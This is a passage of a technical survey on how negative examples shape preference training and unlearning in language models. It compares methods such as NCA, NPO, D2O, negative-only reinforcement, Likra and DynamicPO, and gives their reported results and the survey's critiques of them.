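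### Scoring each response separately

The KL term restrains the whole distribution. Another approach gives each response its own target, so that the implicit rewards cannot all drift together as they can in DPO. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, do this with noise-contrastive estimation. Imagine drawing a response with equal chance from the reference model or from the optimal policy pi*. The probability that it came from pi* is

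pi*(y) / (pi*(y) + pi_ref(y)).

With the policy in training in place of pi*, this becomes sigma(log(pi(y)/pi_ref(y))), the logistic function of DPO's implicit reward at beta = 1. For a preference pair, the Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) loss is

-log sigma(r_w) - (1/2) · log sigma(-r_w) - (1/2) · log sigma(-r_l).

The chosen response counts as one draw from pi* and also as half a draw from the reference model, while the rejected response counts only as half a draw from the reference model.

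The upward push on r_w is sigma(-r_w) - sigma(r_w)/2. It starts at 0.25 and reaches zero when r_w is log 2 (about 0.69), beyond which the loss pushes the chosen response back down. If r_w falls to -2, the upward push grows to 0.82, so the loss directly opposes likelihood displacement. At beta = 1, the chosen response settles at twice its reference probability. At beta = 0.1, the same target is about 1,000 times the reference probability, and the link to pi* is no longer exact. The downward push on the rejected response weakens as that response becomes rare, but it never reverses.

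NCA anchors each response to its own reference probability. It still needs several responses per prompt to decide which one counts as chosen, but how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability depends only on that response's implicit reward.

Chen, He and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning. Averaged over eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, Mistral 7B scored 24.5 percent before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. Nearly all of NCA's lead came from three sets of maths word problems. For the larger Mixtral 8x7B, DPO lowered the average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. They suggest that NCA suits tasks where the chosen response is the right answer, and that DPO may suit open-ended instructions. Consistent with this, DPO scored higher than NCA on Arena-Hard in Gorbatovski and colleagues'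 comparison.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no comparisons, only a label saying whether a single response is desirable. It judges each response's implicit reward against a reference point, which is an estimate of the average implicit reward of the policy's own output and measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. Training aims to move desirable responses above this point and undesirable ones below it. Its effect is strongest near the point and weakens on either side. The method is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In KTO, developers can weight the two kinds of label differently.

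### Unlearning a set of responses

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data, called the forget set. Retraining without that data would achieve this but is usually too expensive. A common substitute is gradient ascent, which minimizes log pi(y) on the forget set. This is the log-difference loss without the chosen response. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent soon reduces the model's output to gibberish.

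Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), deletes the chosen response from the DPO loss instead. If r is the implicit reward of a response in the forget set, the loss is

-(2/beta) · log sigma(-r).

The gradient of negative preference optimization (NPO) is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2 · sigma(r), where r is beta times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the model and under the reference model. This weight is 1 at the start, when r is zero, and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. Suppose beta is 0.1 and a step of gradient ascent always lowers the response's log-probability by 1. The first NPO step also lowers it by 1, but after the log-probability has fallen by 50, an NPO step lowers it by only about 0.013.

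| Fall in log-probability | NPO weight at that point | Steps, gradient ascent | Steps, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 30 | 110 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 50 | 760 |

For large falls, the weight is close to 2 · exp(-beta · fall), so with beta at 0.1, each further fall of 10 takes almost three times as many steps as the last. The total fall grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while under gradient ascent it grows in proportion to that number. Zhang and colleagues prove this difference for logistic regression on a small number of nearly unrelated examples. As beta approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

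Slower divergence gives developers more time to stop training, but the loss still doesn't specify what should replace the forgotten answers. In practice, that constraint comes from a retain set of other training data, on which Zhang and colleagues add an ordinary SFT loss.

The experiments used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Llama 2 7B Chat was first fine-tuned on the full set, then trained to forget some of the authors. A statistical test measured forgetting by checking whether the model's outputs differed from those of a model retrained without those authors. A p-value above 0.05 counted as success, although failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

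When the forget set contained 5 percent of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 percent, only NPO with the retain loss passed, and it also preserved most of the model's general ability. Gradient ascent improved briefly and then collapsed at a point that was hard to predict. With more weight on the retain loss, NPO passed even at 50 or 90 percent.

The retain loss improved forgetting as well as general ability. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, the outputs came closer to those of the retrained model, but a weight of 5 was too high. They suspect that the retain set preserves the normal form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. Training with DPO and "I don't know" as the chosen response gave the model a specific response to make more likely, but the resulting models also tended to claim ignorance of common knowledge.

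### The model's own safer answers

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Negating Negatives* that the preferred responses in safety datasets are often harmful themselves, and that people identify bad responses more reliably than good ones. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), therefore keeps only the human-labelled bad responses and contrasts them with text the model generates.

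For each prompt, the model supplies K responses, 11 in the main experiments. D2O puts the average of their implicit rewards in the place that DPO gives to the chosen response:

-log sigma((average implicit reward of the K responses) - (implicit reward of the bad response)).

The anchor is the model's own non-harmful output, which Duan and colleagues obtain by adding moral instructions to the prompt when they sample. Averaging over the samples also limits the influence of any one harmful sample.

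The experiments started from Alpaca 7B, a 2023 model, and trained it on about 14,000 prompts. Reward models scored its responses for harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 judged how often the trained model beat the original, with ties counted separately.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | -11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | -12.01 | 20 |
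| DPO on human-labelled pairs | -1.02 | -13.39 | 32 |
| DPO with the model's own responses as chosen | -2.97 | -11.88 | 52 |
| Bad responses only, no anchor | -0.91 | -13.49 | 34 |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | -12.45 | 22 |
| D2O | -4.27 | -13.17 | 62 |

Removing the model's own responses leaves the NPO loss without a retain set, and most of the improvement disappears. The version without moral instructions did even worse on harmfulness than the version without these responses. Its samples came from a model that still often gave harmful answers, so training made some of the behaviour it was meant to remove more likely. Duan and colleagues call the method alignment with only human negative samples. The human-labelled examples are all negative, but the method also depends on positive examples from the model, which were good only because the model could already write safer answers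 when told to.

### Penalizing wrong solutions in mathematics

The strictest version of negative training uses no reference model in the loss, no retain set and no sampled positive examples. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this version on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. For each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, the model wrote eight solutions per round. Negative sample reinforcement uses only the wrong solutions, and positive sample reinforcement uses only the correct ones.

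The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. PPO and GRPO use both correct and incorrect solutions. GRPO is related to PPO and compares several solutions to the same problem.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
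| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

With one attempt, training on wrong solutions alone comes within about two points of the best method on every test. With 256 attempts, it is the best or joint best of these methods, while training on correct solutions alone falls below the base model. According to the paper's abstract, training on wrong solutions consistently improves on the base model for every number of attempts, but the table shows no improvement on MATH or AMC23 with 256. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is two problems.

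Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the model's prior, since the probability taken from a wrong token goes mainly to continuations that were already likely. Once the model stops producing an error, the updates against that error stop too. Their entropy measurements support this account. Entropy, which is high when the output is varied, stayed near its original level under negative training and dropped quickly under positive training.

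The two kinds of training have identical objectives. The probabilities of correct and wrong solutions add up to one, so lowering the total for wrong solutions is the same as raising the total for correct ones. Their different results must therefore come from how training estimates the gradient, for example from only eight samples per problem and with several updates per batch. One likely cause is the problems that the model already solves. On these, positive training keeps raising the probability of whichever correct solutions it samples, and these random gains can accumulate on a few of them. Negative training makes no update when all eight solutions are correct.

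In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, switched off. Negative training raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reaches in thinking mode. GRPO reached 93.9 percent, and positive training brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, so this experiment favours a method that relies on the model's prior.

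Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and that performance declined noticeably when negative training continued for hundreds of steps. Also training on correct solutions, at a tenth of their usual weight, avoided the decline. It matched the best single-attempt score on MATH and raised the AIME score at k = 256 to 56.7 percent.

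### Are prohibitions better in principle?

Results like these led Cheng (2026) to argue, in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences. It is a position paper with no experiments, and its evidence comes from others' work, including D2O, NPO, KTO and negative sample reinforcement.

Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one response better than another, because that depends on the user, the situation and many qualities that affect each other. Training on comparisons then picks up simple correlates of preference, such as agreeing with the user. In Cheng's view, errors are separate and finite, and people can check them one at a time. Each prohibition only removes responses, so enough prohibitions leave only responses that are roughly acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's view of science,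 in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it.

The last step depends on how likely the model already was to answer correctly. Removing failures with a total probability of f divides the probability of every other response by 1 - f. If the model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, training must remove all but two millionths of its output before the right answer appears half the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63 percent of the MATH problems at the first attempt, so training had to remove much less. The list of errors is also not always shorter than the list of right answers. For example, a question about a country's capital usually has one right answer and countless wrong ones.

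Results are worse when the prior is poor. Yoon and colleagues found that unlikelihood training on negated questions often replaced the original answer with one of the wrong kind. D2O barely reduced harmfulness without moral instructions. Zhu and colleagues describe negative reinforcement as refining what a model knows rather than teaching it new behaviour.

Penalizing one token with a gradient update can make another penalized token more likely, as Jiang and colleagues showed for unlikelihood training. Gradient updates therefore don't always narrow the set of possible outputs, as a list of prohibitions would. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses provide a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers.

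Several of Cheng's examples also rely on more than negative data, which weakens the argument. D2O raises the probability of the model's own responses, NPO achieved its best results with a retain set, and KTO learns from desirable responses too. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its answers according to written principles, and a rewritten answer can serve as a positive example. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' derivation raises a more basic objection. When every response either succeeds or fails, the objective written with failures is the same as the one written with successes, so neither kind of label is superior in itself.

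There is better support for the weaker claim that people may label bad responses more reliably than good ones. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, DPO reduced harmfulness more when the model's own responses replaced the human-preferred ones. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples. The results were consistent with this when Duan and colleagues tested the small model Phi-3-mini. Adding high-quality positive examples selected with GPT-4o hardly changed the harmfulness score, from -15.13 to -15.35, but raised helpfulness from -2.16 to 0.78.

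## Which negative examples help, and how much

Training on negative examples alone isolates their effect, but developers with preference pairs have to choose which responses to reject and how many. Several studies have varied the negative examples, or left them out, while keeping most other conditions the same.

### When good responses are rare

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared losses with and without a negative gradient. Its simplest test was an artificial problem in which each response had ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and a formula gave its reward. The best responses were rare under the reference model in one version of the problem and close to the model's most likely responses in the other.

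One of the methods, best-of-N, applies SFT to the highest-reward response among N samples. Adding a term that lowered the probability of dispreferred responses greatly improved best-of-N in both versions and made it perform as well as IPO, which already includes a negative gradient. IPO's lead over the best method without a negative gradient was smaller when good responses were already likely. In that case, best-of-N even beat IPO when responses were one token long.

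SFT on chosen responses can raise a response's probability only so far, which helps explain this. Suppose the reference model writes two responses to each prompt and the better one is chosen. A response can be chosen only if the model writes it, so its share of the chosen pool is at most twice its probability under the reference model. A response that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts can reach at most 2 in 1,000 at the SFT optimum, however good it is. With best-of-N, the limit is N in 1,000. The optimum of the regularized objective has no such limit. At beta = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 over another response multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(10), or about 22,000.

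Sampling new responses from the current policy also relaxes the limit, because each round of SFT can double the probability again. Ten rounds could multiply it by up to about 1,000. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling, like the negative gradient, helped most when the best responses were rare.

They then trained language models with rewards based on length. When shorter responses received higher rewards, DPO shortened the output much more than SFT on the chosen responses did. When the reward favoured the average length, the two methods did about equally well. When the ideal length was unusual, DPO on new samples from the current policy did best, ahead of DPO on fixed data, PPO, and SFT on new samples.

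On ordinary preference data, DPO again gained more reward than SFT on the chosen responses, both with Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm and with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. Labellers tend to prefer longer responses than the reference model usually writes, so such data may resemble the case where good responses are rare. However, besides adding a negative term, DPO also weights pairs by their margin, so the best-of-N experiment, which only added a negative term, is cleaner evidence for the effect of the negative gradient.

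SFT on the chosen responses also made the rejected ones more likely on both datasets. DPO made both less likely on AlpacaFarm, but on UltraFeedback it made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's less similar pairs, which can include a GPT-4 response and one from GPT-3.5. Razin and colleagues' later work on similar pairs supports the second explanation, but this comparison can't separate the two because the model and the dataset changed together.

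### Changing the quality of rejected responses

Pan and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed the data. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked five responses to each prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. They ran DPO on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as in their comparison with SFT, using 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback or 4,603 from Open Assistant 2.

One series of runs always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one from high to worst. The other always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one from low to best. Each series had four settings, and the table gives the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest score in each series.

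| Test | UltraFeedback, rejected varied | UltraFeedback, chosen varied | Open Assistant 2, rejected varied | Open Assistant 2, chosen varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| MMLU | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| IFEval | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.6 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The AlpacaEval 2 scores clearly support this, but the other tests support it less consistently. On GSM8K, for example, changing the chosen responses and changing the rejected ones had equally small effects.

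They also report no steady trend as the rejected response gets better or worse, which is true of Open Assistant 2 but not of UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 36.5 percent to 34.5, 34.2 and 33.6 as the rejected responses improved from worst to high, and MMLU and IFEval scores also fell at every step. Worse responses were therefore slightly more useful as negatives there.

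A further experiment separated the quality of the chosen response from the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The reward model scored quality, and a higher score is better.

| Average score of chosen response | Average gap to rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, percent |
|---|---|---|
| -2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| -2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| -3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| -3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
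| -5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| -6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points when the gap was nearly constant. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points from widening the gap while supposedly holding the quality of chosen responses constant, but these gains overstate the effect of the gap because the chosen responses differed by 0.6 and 1.4 in score.

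The source of the rejected responses mattered more than their quality. Pan and colleagues mixed in data whose rejected responses were sampled from the model itself, while keeping the average quality of the chosen responses the same. With 10 percent of such data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent, a larger gain than any change in the quality of the rejected responses had produced. GSM8K rose from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Using 20 percent did no better, and when the chosen responses were low-quality, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was at most 1.9 points.

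### Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found much larger effects in a different setting. Their likelihood-ratio model, Likra, consists of two separately fine-tuned versions of the same language model. The positive head learns right answers to multiple-choice questions, and the negative head learns wrong ones. Both use ordinary maximum likelihood. To answer a question, Likra picks the option with the highest value of

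log p_positive(answer) - log p_negative(answer).

The subtraction happens only at test time, so no training step directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer. This design lets the number of negative examples vary independently of the number of positive ones. It also makes Likra hard to use for generating text, so Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

The experiments used 6,615 training questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, and 39,905 from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

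| Model | ARC: untrained | SFT | Likra | HellaSwag: untrained | SFT | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Most of the gain came suddenly, between 64 and 256 negative examples. For Mistral 7B on ARC, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret estimate that in this phase, one negative example can help as much as ten positive ones. The ratio is lower over the whole training set, where right answers added 6.3 points and wrong answers added a further 14.9, about 2.4 times as much.

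Right answers were nearly unnecessary, since the learning curve looked much the same when the untrained model served as the positive head. A few hundred wrong answers cannot teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to plausible mistakes. SFT on right answers hardly lowered the probability of these mistakes. The negative head learned to give wrong answers more probability and right answers less, although its training included no right answers.

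Near-misses, which are wrong options for the same question, worked better than wrong answers to other science questions, and those worked better than unrelated text. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", whose right answer is table salt, one near-miss is salt water. Even with HellaSwag endings as the wrong answers to science questions, Likra reached 70 percent on ARC, compared with 66 percent for SFT.

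That last result suggests that part of the gain has little to do with learning from mistakes. Both heads give common phrases a high probability, so the subtraction may cancel a preference for familiar wording. The HellaSwag scores also call for caution. A language model wrote that test's wrong endings, so the negative head may partly learn to recognize machine-written text.

### When a change in the negatives changes the optimum

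Pan and colleagues found that the quality of rejected responses matters little, while Hamdan and Yuret found that results depend heavily on which wrong answers are used. The ratio optimum, proportional to pi_ref · (pi_w/pi_l)^(1/beta), shows how both findings can hold. Pan and colleagues use it to argue that changing the rejected pool has little effect if the change involves only responses that are rare in the chosen pool.

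The four-answer example illustrates this with beta = 1. In every row, the chosen pool has shares of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. The original rejected pool gives C a share of 0.6, and each further row moves half of that share to another answer. The data determine D's probability only in the second row, and it is assumed to be zero in the others.

| Rejected pool | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
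| Original | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Half of C's share moved to D | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Half of C's share moved to B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Half of C's share moved to A | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0 |

Labellers never choose D, so rejecting it more often hardly changes the probabilities of A and B. Rejecting B more often nearly halves B's probability, and rejecting A more often makes B the most likely answer. For a real language model, the pools overlap more in features such as style and reasoning than in exact wording, because long responses rarely occur twice.

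Likra fits one head to each of the two pools, so its score estimates log(pi_w/pi_l). At test time, the model must separate right answers from the same kind of wrong options that the negative head has learned. Changing those negatives directly affects the comparison that decides the answer. In Pan and colleagues' data, the best response may differ from each poorer one in much the same ways, so replacing one poor response with another would change the contrast less.

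The tasks also differ, because Likra only has to rank the options it receives, whereas a model must write a good response to score well on AlpacaEval 2. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes through a graph, the policy ranked nearly perfectly but never produced a valid route. The ten-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence of how much negative examples improve writing.

The studies also differ in what makes a negative example close to a positive one. Hamdan and Yuret's near-misses are plausible but wrong. Pan and colleagues' high-ranked responses may be nearly as good as the chosen ones, so lowering their probability can also discourage good qualities. In open-ended writing, the closest equivalent of a near-miss is a mistake the model is likely to make. The gain from adding the model's own responses as negatives fits this explanation, although Pan and colleagues did not test it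 directly.

### Moderately bad responses

Researchers also disagree about how large the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses should be. Pan and colleagues cite Khaki and colleagues (2024), who found similar results whether the rejected response was the worst of several or a random one. They also cite Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) and Xiao and colleagues (2025), who found that moderate gaps help. One possible reason is that a moderately bad response is clearly worse than the chosen one, but the model is still reasonably likely to write it. This explanation is consistent with MC-PO's gains from hard negatives and its collapse when the rejected response was nearly a copy of the chosen one.

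Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, argue that wrong solutions to a maths problem differ in value, because one may contain more correct steps than another. Ordinary DPO trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions ignores this. They collected ten solutions to each of about 10,800 problems and had ChatGPT score them from -100 to 100. Their loss compares every pair of solutions with different scores, and gives more weight to pairs whose scores are further apart.

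In the reported experiments, TPO consistently outperformed DPO across five models. But TPO also changes the weight of individual reasoning steps and uses more solutions per problem than DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of grading the wrong solutions or show which grade is most useful.

### Too many easy negatives

More negative examples can also make a model worse. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend the next song, book or game from a user's history. The chosen response is the item the user picked next, and any other item can serve as a negative. At test time, the model has to find the right item among 20 wrong ones.

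DMPO, a version of DPO for several negatives, compares the chosen item's implicit reward with the average implicit reward of the negatives. On the music dataset LastFM, Llama 2 7B found the right item 62.2 percent of the time after DMPO training with one negative per example. Accuracy rose to 63.3 percent with three negatives but fell to 58.5 percent with fifteen. In the runs with many negatives, the training loss kept falling while accuracy stagnated or declined.

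Averaging can explain this. Suppose beta is 1 and the implicit rewards are 0 for the chosen item, -5 for each of fourteen easy negatives, and 1 for one hard negative. The negatives average -4.6, so the margin is 4.6, and the loss and the weight on the whole example are both only 0.01. The hard negative receives a fifteenth of that weight, so training hardly pushes it down, even though its implicit reward is higher than the chosen item's. In a DPO pair with only the chosen item and the hard negative, the weight would be 0.73.

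Hu and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to easy negatives dominating the gradient. They found that the share of negatives at least as likely as the right item rose from 6.3 to 7.6 percent during DMPO training. Their method, DynamicPO, trains only on negatives that are more likely than the right item. If there are none, it sorts the negatives into three groups by log-likelihood and uses the most likely group. It also adjusts beta for each selected negative.

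The table gives accuracy on LastFM in percent for DMPO and two other losses that use several negatives.

| Loss | Best result without selection | 19 negatives | 19 negatives with DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 63.3 (3 negatives) | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| MPPO | 69.2 (5 negatives) | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| S-DPO | 67.5 (19 negatives) | 67.5 | 68.4 |

S-DPO's performance did not decline with many negatives, so a large number of them isn't harmful in itself. Its loss has the same form as MC-PO's loss with several rejected responses. This form gives each negative a weight that grows with the exponential of its implicit reward. In the example with fifteen negatives, the hard one would receive a weight of 0.71, about a thousand times its weight under DMPO.

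Selecting negatives accounts for most of DynamicPO's benefit. In the main experiments with fifteen negatives, DMPO scored 58.5 percent on LastFM. Keeping only the three most likely negatives raised this to 64.9 percent, and the full method reached 66.6 percent. Small differences are uncertain because LastFM has only 1,220 listening histories, and scores changed by up to 2 points when Hu and colleagues repeated some runs on different hardware. DMPO's decline is clearly larger than this, but MPPO's decline of 2.7 points is less certain.

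Unlike maths problems with known answers, recommendation data also contain items wrongly labelled as negatives. A user who skipped a song may never have noticed it, and may even like it. The negatives to which the model assigns the highest probability could include many such songs. DynamicPO still improved accuracy, so these errors did not outweigh the benefit of hard negatives on the datasets tested.

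### The negative term at different stages of training

A negative example's usefulness may also depend on when in training it is used. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) splits the gradients of several losses into a positive part, which makes responses more likely, and a negative part, which makes them less likely. It then measures how each part moves the model towards the responses it would give at the end of training.

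The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Have the final model answer prompts that it did not see in training. These answers are the endpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the endpoints' negative log-likelihood and the gradient of each part of the training loss.
4. Take the inner product of the two gradients. A positive value means that a small step on that part makes the endpoints more likely.

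For DPO and PPO, these values closely matched the actual change in the endpoints' likelihood after one step. But the endpoints are what the trained model writes, so making them more likely isn't necessarily an improvement.

NPO, whose loss has only a negative term, scored above zero throughout an unlearning run. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that negative training can lead towards a stable target without specifying it. The evidence is weak because any increase in the likelihood of the endpoints over the run would have to be attributed to the negative term, since the loss has no other.

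The results for DPO are more informative because the positive and negative parts can differ. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from that dataset, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers, while the negative part had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative part worked against this movement. Later in training, their effects reversed. With Qwen3 1.7B, the negative part again moved the model towards its final answers on these prompts only later in training.

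A part can be useful even when it works against the endpoints. Win rates fell when Wang and colleagues removed the negative part early in training or the positive part late. They suggest that each part restrains the other while the other leads.

In PPO and GRPO, which train on the model's own samples, the positive part consistently moved the model towards the endpoints, while the negative part consistently opposed this movement. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that negative updates keep the model exploring other responses, which agrees with the varied output Zhu and colleagues observed under negative sample reinforcement. For PPO, however, the two parts together scored slightly below zero at the checkpoints. That score doesn't explain how training reached its final answers, unless updates between checkpoints or other parts of the training objective moved the model there.

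Wang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative one:

2 · (1 - lambda) · (positive part) + 2 · lambda · (negative part).

Here lambda rises during training, and lambda = 1/2 gives ordinary DPO. The modified loss had higher average win rates than DPO on Pythia 2.8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3 8B, with three runs each. The schedule weakens early negative updates, which seems to conflict with the finding that removing them does harm. But it strengthens the positive part at the same time, and its settings determine whether either part disappears completely. The gains are therefore better evidence for adjusting the balance during training than for a particular explanation of why it helps.

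### Larger models and missing comparisons

None of these studies tested a model with more than about 9 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the results hold for frontier models. A stronger reference model writes good responses more often, which should reduce the advantage of a negative gradient if Tajwar and colleagues are right about rare responses. But the developers of the strongest model can't take chosen responses from a stronger one, as many developers of small models do, so they may depend more on the contrast between their own model's better and worse answers.

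None of the studies varied the quality, plausibility and source of the rejected responses independently in open-ended writing. High-quality responses are often also likely, and a model's own responses differ from another model's in both quality and style. The gain Pan and colleagues found from on-policy data could therefore come from more relevant mistakes, more familiar wording or both.

None of these studies tested unrelated text as the rejected responses for DPO in open-ended writing either, so it is unclear whether irrelevant negatives would help there as they helped Likra.
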